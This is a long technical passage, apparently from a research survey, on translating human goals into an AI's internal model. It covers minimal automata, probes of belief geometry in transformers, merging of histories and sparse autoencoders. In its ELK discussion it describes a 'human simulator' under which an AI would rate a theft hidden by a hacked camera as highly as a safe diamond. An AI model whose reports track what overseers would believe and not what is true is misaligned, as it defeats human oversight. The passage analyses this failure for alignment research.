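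|---|---|---|
| The agent is in the interior, and one step right takes it to the right end | location 3 | location 4 |
| One step left does not take the agent to the left end, but a second step does | location 3 | location 3 |

The experiments agree everywhere in the old corridor but not in the new one. The old model doesn't determine whether "location 3" meant "next to the right end" or "two steps from the left end". De Blanc's map, which gives new location 3 about half the value of new location 4, is a kind of compromise between these two meanings.

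Kosoy describes the general problem as extending a reward function from the states of one model to the much larger space of all possible instrumental states. She does not know whether de Blanc's method produces a reward function that respects mixtures, and sees no reason why it should. One could choose the extension that varies least, but there is usually more than one such extension. One could also choose the experiment with the shortest computer program. This would probably favour new location 4, since its experiment needs only one move, but it is unclear why program length should determine what someone meant.

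### A human model that is correct but coarser

An AI system might also know everything a person knows and simply observe the world in more detail. Suppose both use the same actions, both have correct and deterministic models, and a function f turns each of the AI's observations into one of the person's. Replacing every output x in the AI's model with f(x) gives a deterministic model of the same behaviour that the person's model describes. By the Myhill-Nerode argument, this new model reduces to the person's minimal model. Each reachable state of the AI's model therefore maps to exactly one state of the person's minimal model, and the person's goal translates as long as reducing the person's model preserved it.

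For example, an AI that sees a count modulo 4 has four states, and a person who sees only whether the count is even has two. Counts 0 and 2 map to the person's even state, E, so the person's wish for an even count becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) over the AI's four states. The finer model causes no trouble because the person never distinguished 0 from 2. If the person also could not tell some actions apart, such as entering a 1 and entering a 0, the results would look random to them, and the argument would no longer apply.

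Randomness can break the translation even when the actions are the same. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, show this with a process that has three states and no actions. The following probabilities satisfy their conditions:

| Current state | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| c | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

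An AI that observes the state directly needs only two states to predict the future, {a, b} and {c}, since a and b lead to the same forecasts. A person sees A when the state is a, and B when it is b or c. Bayes' rule gives the person these forecasts:

| What the person has seen | Probability that the state is b | Probability that the next observation is A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 |
| A, B | 0.500 | 0.375 |
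| A, B, B | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| A, B, B, B | 0.071 | 0.268 |

A longer run of Bs makes state c more likely, so the forecast keeps falling towards 0.25 without reaching it. The person's minimal model therefore has infinitely many states, one for each number of Bs since the last A, while the AI's has two. So the coarser view of the world has the larger canonical model, and the AI's model does not reduce to it because no function can map two states onto infinitely many.

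In a deterministic model with a known starting state, past actions determine the current state, so the AI's more detailed observations reveal nothing the person couldn't also work out. In a random model, the AI can learn from those observations what happened, while the person remains unsure. The state in the person's model then partly records their own uncertainty, and an AI can predict the world well without keeping that record.

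An AI that stored all its observations could still work out the person's state by coarsening each observation and running the person's model on the result. But this gives the AI only what the person would believe. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls such a map a human simulator, because it translates the observations and then fills in the rest as a human would. The alternative is direct translation, a map between the parts of the two models that reflect the same underlying reality. ARC did not know how to find one and feared that searching for any workable map would produce the human simulator instead. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one world where a diamond is safe and another where a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The observations are identical, so the human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, and an AI whose utility function was translated this way would rate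 the theft as highly as the safe diamond.

*Software in the natural world* also gives conditions under which a coarse variable's minimal model is a reduction of the fine one. The simplest, which Rosas and colleagues call information closure, is that the fine details add nothing to forecasts of the coarse variable beyond what its own past provides. They prove that this is sufficient if the coarse variable is a function of the current fine state. Closure fails in the three-state example because b and c lead to a with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, and closure would require these to be equal.

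A map between the minimal models can also exist without closure, and then it may be useless. Rosas and colleagues describe a process with four equally likely starting states:

| Current state | The person sees | Next state (equal odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | A | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | B | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | B | 3 or 4 |

To the person, the observations look like fair coin tosses. The person's minimal model has one state, and the AI can map all of its states to it. But the AI can predict the next observation with certainty, since states 1 and 3 always lead to A, and 2 and 4 always lead to B. Someone who wanted to see A next would want the AI to use this information, but a translation through the person's one-state model discards it.

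For goals about the coarse variable itself, a better target is the υ-machine, which the same authors define and name after the Greek letter upsilon. Its states are the coarsest grouping of fine histories that predicts the coarse variable as well as the full histories do. If the coarse variable is a function of the current fine state, the υ-machine is always a reduction of the AI's own minimal model, whether or not closure holds. In the three-state example it has two states, {a, b} and {c}. The probability that A comes next is 1/2 from {a, b} and 1/4 from {c}. A person who wants to see A can rely on these forecasts even though the AI has no counterpart to the person's own states.

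A correct but coarser human model therefore causes less trouble than the infinite list of states suggests, if people state their goals in terms of variables the AI also observes. The υ-machine does not apply to goals about hidden causes in the person's model.

### What approximate merging can repair

Merging states whose predictions differ only slightly works well for goals that an agent can test. Suppose the result of a test determines the utility, and the possible utilities span a range R. If two states give probabilities of the results that differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of results), their expected utilities differ by at most εR. When ε is small, merging the states therefore causes only a small error, unless R is huge.

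Merged states can differ greatly in expected utility. Suppose a reactor has two states, one with a 0.001 probability of a leak and the other with a 0.03 probability, and a leak is detectable and has a utility of −1,000. A tolerance of 0.05 allows us to merge the states, but their expected utilities are −1 and −30. We could use a smaller tolerance where the stakes are high, but to do this in another agent's model, we would already need to know which of its states have high stakes.

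Tolerance also removes the guarantee of a unique minimal model, because closeness, unlike equivalence, isn't transitive. If a test has probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 in three states, a tolerance of 0.05 allows us to merge the first two states or the last two, but not all three, and the states' behaviour doesn't determine which pair to merge.

Approximation can reconcile some models that differ. For example, one corridor might have 100 locations and another 101. An agent walking right from the left end sees no difference until the 99th move. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a difference at that point has a weight of about 0.00003. Both ends of one corridor therefore have near-perfect counterparts in the other. A goal of standing at the right end translates almost exactly, but a goal of standing in location 50 does not, because several locations near the middle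 of the longer corridor fit about equally well.

If a distinction makes no difference to predictions, changing the tolerance on those predictions cannot restore it. For example, counts 0 and 2 are at distance zero in any measure that compares only behaviour.

### Learning the concept from human answers

If the models don't determine the translation, people could supply the missing information by labelling examples. A developer might collect simple cases where people know for certain whether the diamond is in the vault, and train a program to answer the same question about cases that people can't judge. ARC considers learning this kind of map between an AI's model and a human's to be the core difficulty of ELK, and closely related to ontology identification.

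There is an argument that no automatic method can do this reliably from a finite set of easy cases. It makes two modest demands on the method:

- It must never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
- It must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

If a method meets both demands, we can add its new "yes" cases to the easy set and run it again. The enlarged set contains no false "yes", so we can keep repeating this for as long as we can find suitable predictors. Even a method that generalises safely by only a little each time could therefore keep going until it covers every case.

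The conclusion is troubling because extending a concept to very unfamiliar cases seems to depend on what people want from it. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. All its organs work, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Moving or rotating either one does no harm, so the method would have to treat reflection as important for dogs but not for diamonds. It is hard to see how this distinction could come from labels that contained only factual answers about ordinary cases. Stopping before the strange cases does not avoid the difficulty, because choosing where to stop also requires some knowledge of what people value.

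This is not yet an impossibility proof, because nobody has shown that repeating the method would reach every case, and the argument assumes that someone can find a suitable predictor at each stage. Its first demand also assumes that every case has a true answer. If "is the dog healthy?" has a true answer for the mirror-image dog, then the meaning of "healthy" was fixed in advance, and the method only had to find it. If it has no true answer, we should exclude the case from the start, and safe generalisation within the remaining cases looks much less mysterious.

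A less ambitious method could answer "ambiguous" and leave those cases alone. An AI that looked only for plans with a clear "yes" could keep a diamond safe without deciding whether diamond dust counts as a diamond. This is the best reply to the argument, because being cautious takes less knowledge of human values than resolving every hard case. But it still takes some. A person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the dog was clearly healthy.

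A canonical model would help with only part of this. It would separate the ordinary dog from its mirror image, because feeding them produces different results. If people gave different labels to two cases that the model merges, we would also learn that their concept depends on something outside the model. But the model would not determine the labels for states that people haven't labelled. In the corridor with a lamp, labels for five of the eight states leave eight ways to label the other three. A preference for simple rules would narrow these down, possibly to "the lamp is on", but how simple a rule is depends on the language it is written in.

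More labels of the same kind also wouldn't separate direct translation from the human simulator. The developer chose easy cases that people can judge correctly, and the two agree on all such cases. They disagree where people would be fooled, but people would label those cases incorrectly.

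## Whether trained networks hold the minimal model

Translating a goal through a minimal model requires a map from each agent's internal states to the model's states. A neural network's internal states are its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes input. Training shapes these numbers without anyone choosing what they represent, so finding out whether a usable map exists takes experiments.

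A network can hold a minimal model in two senses, which experiments often fail to distinguish. The first is that the minimal state is decodable, meaning that some simple, fixed function of the activations gives it. The second is that the network has merged equivalent histories, meaning that any two histories with the same future behaviour produce the same activations. For example, a network that must output whether a count is even might do so by counting modulo 4. Whether the count is even or odd can be decoded from its activations, but the network has not merged counts 0 and 2. A network that tracks only whether the count is even or odd has merged them.

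Translation only requires that the minimal state can be decoded from the network's internal state, because the map may send many internal states to one minimal state. But while a network that has merged counts 0 and 2 can't value them differently, further training could lead a network that keeps them separate to prefer one count to the other. That preference would have no translation, because both counts correspond to the same minimal state.

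Most of the experiments restrict the decoder to a linear map. Without this limit, a powerful enough decoder could compute any function of the history from a network that only stored its whole input, so successful decoding would be little evidence that the network had computed the function itself.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, on sequences from random processes with known hidden states. The networks' only task was to predict the next token, or symbol, in the sequence.

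One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version that Riechers and colleagues used in later experiments, the hidden state stays the same at each step with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The process then emits the token that matches the new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs and forecasts:

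| Tokens so far | Belief in state 1 | Belief in state 2 | Belief in state 3 | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |

The three beliefs always add up to 1, so each row is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The minimal predictive model has a state for each of these infinitely many points, but two coordinates are enough to locate any of them.

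Shai and colleagues looked for this triangle in their transformer's residual stream, which holds a 64-dimensional vector for each position in the sequence. Every layer adds to this vector. For every possible input, they recorded the activations a and worked out the correct belief b. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constant vector c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b. A fixed linear map like this is called a linear probe.

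The probe recovered the fractal from a two-dimensional part of the final layer's 64 dimensions, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It still worked when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the best-fitting probe sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

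Mess3 is an easy test, however, because its next-token forecast contains the same information as the belief. In the version above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the same formula holds for the other tokens and their states. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore have that information in its last layer. The belief's linear form in the network is still a real finding, since a transformer's last layer supplies the logarithms of its probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. But the experiment cannot show that a network keeps information it does not need for its next prediction.

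### Information that matters later

The Random-Random-XOR process is better suited to that question. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is a fair coin toss either way, but the observer needs both bits to predict the third.

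This process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues could not find the geometry of these states in the final layer or any other single layer, but they found it when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. The network had kept distinctions between belief states that it did not need for predicting the next token. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the belief states decoded by the probe (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token forecasts explained only 31%.

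Next-token training can produce this result because the network is trained to predict every token in a sequence. A network that discards the first bit does just as well on the second prediction but fails on the third. A recurrent network carries a single state from step to step, so to predict as well as possible it must keep all the information that later predictions need in that state. A transformer need not keep it all in one layer, because later positions can attend to the earlier layers of previous positions. Its final layer can then drop whatever the current prediction doesn't use, which would explain why no single layer held the full belief.

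A network can predict well without storing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Linear storage is therefore a tendency of training, and if a linear probe fails, the network may still store the beliefs in another form.

A linear probe also can't show which hidden-state model a network uses. For example, a linear map turns the flipping-bit model's beliefs into the sticky model's, so a probe would decode both equally well from the same network. The experiments are evidence about the states of the minimal predictive model, not about the hidden causes a programmer might have in mind.

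### The same geometry in different networks

Translation between two agents requires both to contain the minimal model, even if their designs differ. Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer and three types of recurrent network on each of four processes (one classical, two quantum and one post-quantum, in the sense of memory described earlier). Each network had four 64-dimensional layers and read sequences of eight tokens. The probe used all the layers together.

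In all sixteen networks, the probe recovered the belief geometry of the smallest generalised model of the process. For transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, the researchers also compared the angles between pairs of decoded beliefs with the angles between the true ones, and found R² values of 0.99 to 1.00. The beliefs of a model that remembers only the last three tokens fitted much worse, with R² between 0.36 and 0.88. For the Bloch Walk, a quantum process, the three-token model has 64 states, so a layer had just enough dimensions to represent it.

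That comparison rules out only one classical approximation. In the three-token models of the quantum and post-quantum processes, many beliefs are either identical or completely distinct, so they would fit any smoothly varying activations badly. A larger classical model could fit them much better. Riechers and colleagues also used one random seed throughout, so the sixteen results do not show how much a network varies between training runs.

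Even so, this is the best direct evidence that networks of different designs share a target for translation. If someone assigns a utility to each hidden state of Mess3, the expected utility of a situation is a linear function of the belief over those states. One probe would recover that value from the transformer and another would recover it from the LSTM, without matching activations between the two networks. Riechers and colleagues did not assign utilities, but they fitted the maps that such a translation would use.

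A probe's average error can be misleading for this purpose. Riechers and colleagues weight each sequence by its probability, which makes sense for measuring how well a network represents a process. But suppose a situation arises once in a thousand sequences, and in it the probe gives one hidden state 0.22 too much probability and another 0.22 too little. This adds only about 0.0001 to the weighted mean squared error, but if the diamond disappears in that situation, the translation fails where it matters most.

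### How much an untrained network already gives

A high R² may also have little to do with training. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint record of two interacting agents, where each agent's output is the other's input. They then decoded an observer's beliefs about each agent's hidden state. In one arrangement, a linear probe reached an R² of at least 0.83 for both agents before the transformer had been trained at all.

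Mess3 shows how this can happen. After three tokens, the last token alone explains about 82% of the variance in the correct belief, because each token is strong evidence about the current state. An untrained transformer's weights are random, but its activations still depend on the last token, so a linear probe can learn the average correct belief for each token. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that a probe on the first layer can already represent any function of the current token and its position.

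So an R² of 0.85 may be almost no evidence that a network tracks beliefs. Comparing the unexplained variance is more informative. In the arrangement that began at 0.83 or above, R² reached at least 0.998 after 50,000 training steps, so the unexplained share fell from at most 17% to at most 0.2%. Across the runs of both arrangements, it fell by a factor of 40 to 280. Probes for the beliefs of unrelated sequences explained almost nothing throughout, and probes for beliefs from two steps earlier also did much worse than probes for current beliefs.

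The earlier results hold up reasonably well by this standard. Riechers and colleagues report that the root-mean-square error for the Bloch Walk was more than 80% lower in the trained network than in an untrained one, so the mean squared error was more than 96% lower. The Random-Random-XOR result is harder to explain by the last token alone, because many of the distinctions it tests depend on earlier tokens. But a probe that uses every layer has more inputs, which makes an untrained baseline even more necessary.

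### Separate places for separate parts

The minimal model does not specify how a situation divides into concepts such as a lamp and a location. If a network stored these concepts in separate places, a goal about only one of them would be easier to translate. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks store such parts separately. They ran three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk as independent processes and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data labeled token 347, for instance, as a combination of five parts.

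A network could represent its beliefs about these five processes in two ways. The joint form is a single vector with one coordinate for every combination of the processes' coordinates. Each process needs three coordinates, so the joint vector has 3⁵ = 243, and it varies in 242 dimensions because beliefs are normalised. The factored form keeps a separate belief for each process, which varies in two dimensions, for a total of 10. If the processes are independent, the factored form loses no information, because the joint belief is the product of the separate ones.

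The trained network used the factored form. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the network's activations. After training, it took 11. The factored form predicts 10 dimensions and the joint form predicts 135. The subspaces for the five processes were also close to orthogonal, so moving along one hardly changed the others. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint form, but Shai and colleagues found similar results in networks with 480. The pattern was less clear in wider recurrent networks.

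The researchers then made the factored form less accurate by sometimes replacing the token with a random one, without marking the replacement. This makes beliefs about the processes depend on each other. If a token suggests a very unlikely output for the first process, it is probably noise, so an observer should also give it less weight as evidence about the second. The factored form can't store this dependence. Yet at every noise level, the networks first settled into about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually expanded to recover the lost accuracy.

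This preference can make some values harder to translate. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two lamps is on, but not which. A factored belief gives each lamp a 0.5 probability of being on and drops the connection between them. If someone's utility is 1 when exactly one lamp is on and 0 otherwise, their expected utility should be 1, but the separate beliefs give 0.5. Goals about one part of the world translate well through a factored representation, but goals about how the parts relate depend on information that a network may have discarded.

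The five-process experiment has the same weakness as Mess3. The belief about each process corresponds exactly to the forecast for that process's next output, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore shows how networks arrange the information they need to predict the next token, but not whether they keep any other information.

Ehrlich and colleagues extended the result to parts that influence each other. In one setup, up to five agents pass messages around a ring. With five agents, the joint form would need 124 dimensions to cover 95% of the variance, about eleven times as many as the factored form. The trained network's dimension count stayed within one of the factored form's.

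They also tested what happens when the network sees less. Two agents had five hidden states each, and the network received the outputs of either both agents or only one. With both, the correct beliefs factor and occupy about 8 dimensions. With one, they become entangled and need about 22, because the observer must also track what the hidden agent might have done. For the same reason, a person with a coarser view than an AI can have a larger minimal model than the AI does. As the theory predicts, the networks used more dimensions when they saw only one agent's outputs, but they exceeded the minimum in both cases, using 27 dimensions on average with one agent's outputs and 16 with both.

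Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. A division into interacting parts therefore always exists, and there may be several. Which division a transformer tends to learn is an open question, so two networks could both be factored and still divide the world differently.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information that the network does not use. To test whether a trained network uses its beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent in the final layer with the belief from a different sequence, and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. If the network uses these beliefs, its next prediction should match the one Bayes' rule gives for the new combination.

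In the main experiment, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and this target. When the researchers moved the belief only part of the way, the prediction matched the Bayesian forecast for the intermediate belief. This is strong evidence that the network computes its predictions from the separate beliefs.

The method did not work for every process. When one of the agents was a process called the simple nonunifilar source, which has two states and two symbols, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases. In the fourth, they left the prediction further from the target than no edit would have, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why.

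The researchers also could not run the probe in reverse to find the directions that affected the output, so they had to fit a second map, from beliefs to activations. A probe can use any direction in which the activations mirror the belief, including directions that vary little and have almost no influence on the output. A translated goal that relies on a probe could therefore be accurate on every test and still depend on a copy of the belief that the network doesn't use.

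### Whether networks merge equivalent histories

None of the probe results shows that equivalent histories lead to the same activations. A probe uses only some directions in activation space, so it can map two activations to the same belief even when they are far apart in other directions. The dimension counts are closer to a test of whether equivalent histories merge. If 11 dimensions hold 95% of the variance, most of the difference between activations must be in those 11. But the remaining 5% could still encode whether a count was 0 or 2, and a later goal could depend on that distinction even if it accounts for little variance.

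In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed merging directly. They trained a 100-unit recurrent network on every sequence of up to ten bits to report whether the number of 1s was even or odd, the same task that the machine with states E and O performs. During training, they repeatedly extracted an automaton from the network, counting two histories as the same state if both produced the same activations.

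The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for each training sequence, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. Then, around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until a finite number remained. At that point the network gave correct answers for sequences far longer than any in its training data, in tests on lengths of up to 10,000.

Training doesn't reward merging directly, and van Rossem and Saxe trace it to continuity. Suppose two histories require the same answer and have nearby activations, but the network is right about only one of them. Moving the other activation towards the first also moves its output towards the correct answer. Training therefore pulls the two together. From a simplified model of this process, the researchers derive two conditions for a complete merger. The histories must require the same outputs after every continuation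 in the training data, and

C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

where N is the number of those continuations and n is the length of the shortest. The length of the shorter history is m, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. G is the factor by which the network, before training, shrinks the distance between two activations at each step, and it is below 1 if the initial weights are small.

The first condition is the Myhill-Nerode test, restricted to the training data. All 103,460 pairs of histories that the network merged satisfied it, since they agreed on every possible future output. The second condition explains why merging can stop early. Since G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m when the rest is fixed. With small initial weights, pairs of long histories therefore merge first, and pairs of short ones may never merge. The final automaton can be finite and correct but still contain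 redundant states. The count of merged pairs shows that the network never merged histories it should have kept apart, but not whether it merged all the histories it could have.

Van Rossem and Saxe claim that the network's automaton must be correct on sequences of every length if the training data includes all sequences of length up to the size of the task's own automaton. This can fail when the network's automaton has redundant states, because two automata with j and k states can agree on all words of up to j + k − 3 letters and still differ on a longer one. Agreement with the two-state machine on words of up to ten letters guarantees agreement on all longer words only if the network's automaton has ten states or fewer.

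Merging also affects translation, because a probe fitted on short histories is reliable on long ones only if they produce similar activations. They do in a network that has merged its states. But if the network is still in the tree phase, each longer history can produce activations unlike any used to fit the probe, so a probe that fits the training lengths perfectly may still fail on longer histories.

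Recurrent networks suit this analysis because each has a single state that it updates step by step. A transformer processes the whole context at once. Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that it can learn to simulate automata through shortcuts, so it may compute the right final state without passing through the states in between.

The evidence on merging in language models is indirect. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, propose that these models group inputs that are equivalent for some computation and reuse one internal state for each group. They take the Myhill-Nerode classes as a precedent. To test this, they first taught models a broad rule about remainders after division, leaving out one type of case. They then taught a different answer for that type while repeating the earlier examples.

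The models often applied the broad rule to the missing type, as one would expect if all the cases shared a state. When the models then learned the exception, they tended to apply it to cases whose answers should have stayed the same as well. This happened with two kinds of further training and when the examples were only in the prompt. Park and Choi describe this only as behavioural evidence. The cases could have separate but similar activations, and training would still tend to change them together.

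Under either explanation, the result suggests that changes of ontology could cause problems. Someone who has never had a reason to separate carbon-14 from ordinary carbon will group them together. If a physicist later decides that only one of them counts as diamond, the network has to split a state, or a cluster of similar states, without disturbing its other outputs, which the models in this experiment often couldn't do.

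### From small processes to language models

In small synthetic processes, researchers can calculate every hidden state and every correct belief, so they can tell a network that tracks beliefs from one that only imitates this on common inputs. This makes the experiments useful for refuting general claims. The Random-Random-XOR result shows that next-token training can teach a network more than the next token, and the hand-built network shows that good prediction doesn't require linear beliefs.

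These results are much weaker evidence about how often larger networks behave this way. The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The theory also describes optimal predictors, and the small networks came very close to optimal. Language models are not optimal, and Shai and colleagues say that further work is needed on what happens to beliefs when prediction is suboptimal.

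A language model's residual stream is also too small to store a joint belief about many facts linearly. If a text depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, a joint belief about them varies in 2²⁰ − 1 dimensions, more than a million, whereas the residual stream has thousands. The model must therefore compress the belief. Shai and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that this puts larger models under extreme pressure to factor, because separate beliefs about the 20 facts need only 20 dimensions. This is plausible, and small networks' early tendency to factor supports it. If they are right, a language model would hold at best an approximation to the minimal model. It would first lose the connections between facts, which some goals depend on.

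These networks also differ from the agents whose values people want to translate, because they were all trained to predict or classify sequences and none chose actions. Even in the work on interacting agents, the transformer observed both agents from outside. The ε-transducer covers every course of action, but a network trained on a record of other agents' behaviour has no examples of the courses they never took. It could match the record perfectly and still lack the distinctions that only those courses of action would reveal.

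Researchers can sometimes test for merging without calculating beliefs. In many board games, for example, different orders of moves lead to the same position with the same legal continuations, so researchers can check whether a network treats these equivalent histories alike. A network may fail this test even if a world model can be decoded from it. As Ehrlich and colleagues note, Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that a decodable world model can still be incoherent.

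## Reading concepts out of redundant and superposed representations

Suppose developers want to tell from a network's activations whether a lamp is on. This would be easy if the network kept one number for the lamp and used it for nothing else. But training rewards a network only for its outputs, and many different internal representations can produce the same outputs. These representations can differ from the easy case in three ways, each of which causes a different problem.

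The network may hold several copies of one variable. For example, activation s might be 1 if the last press of the switch turned the lamp on, and activation b might be 1 if a nearby wall is bright. If s and b always agree in the training data, then w·s + (1 − w)·b correctly indicates whether the lamp is on for any value of w, so the data can't determine w.

It may also keep distinctions that don't affect behaviour, like the network that counts modulo 4 but reports only whether the count is even.

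The last departure is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three facts: whether a lamp is on, a door is open and a window is open. Each fact has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart. The activation is the sum of the directions of the facts that are true. To read a fact, we take the dot product of the activation with that fact's direction:

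| True facts | Lamp reading | Door reading | Window reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| lamp and door | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we count any reading above 0.25 as "true", we get seven of the eight combinations right. The exception is the last row, where the three directions cancel and the activation is the same as when no fact is true. No decoder could tell these two cases apart. If this combination is rare, a network loses little by storing the facts this way. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks do this on a large scale, since most features are absent from most inputs.

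### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f(x), most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The function σ outputs no negative numbers and sets most entries to zero. Each entry of f(x) is called a latent, and its column in W_dec is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)), where S penalises lists with many active latents and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers choose the number of latents, called the dictionary size, before training.

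If each latent matched one concept, the dictionary would be an ontology that developers could read. They could find the latent for diamond and attach the goal to it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the latents deserve this role. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. (This is a claim about the parts of a representation, whereas a canonical model in automata theory is a set of whole states.)

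To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the two dictionaries overlap, and the new latent should replace an old one. Testing every combination would take too long, so they were guided by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction.

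The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 of this kind, and adding them to the dictionary of 768 cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The larger dictionary's error was about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The error was still falling at the largest size, so no dictionary in the series was complete.

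A larger dictionary is not necessarily better, though. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a latent for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. Both reconstruct equally well, but the sparsity penalty favours the dictionary of nine, which has no separate latents for colours and shapes.

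To find out whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of another autoencoder. The new autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given a description of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The new latents also resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

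These results make it hard to treat the latents of a large dictionary as indivisible units. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so something specific to Einstein may remain in the other 45%. An autoencoder will also break down any set of directions it is given, so the breakdown doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

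Composition is a smaller problem than incompleteness when translating a goal. If the goal is about blue things, we can add up the latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, but we can't recover a concept missing from the dictionary this way.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart in the other dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random seed changes. Different ways of counting matches may explain part of the gap. Leask and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and several latents can share one counterpart. According to the survey, frequent features with a clear meaning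 tend to be stable, while rare ones vary substantially.

Even a stable latent can be an unreliable detector. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. A latent for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate latent for "short" already includes that information. Similarly, a latent for diamonds could fail to activate on diamonds in engagement rings, and a developer who had tested it only on loose stones would not know.

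Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from a known list of features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

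When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the 3,200 features; one found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each example, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. This is discouraging for anyone whose goal concerns a rare event, such as the theft of a diamond.

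Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose weights were partly random, this time on real language models. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. If high scores on these measures showed that an autoencoder had found the network's own features, the gaps should have been much larger.

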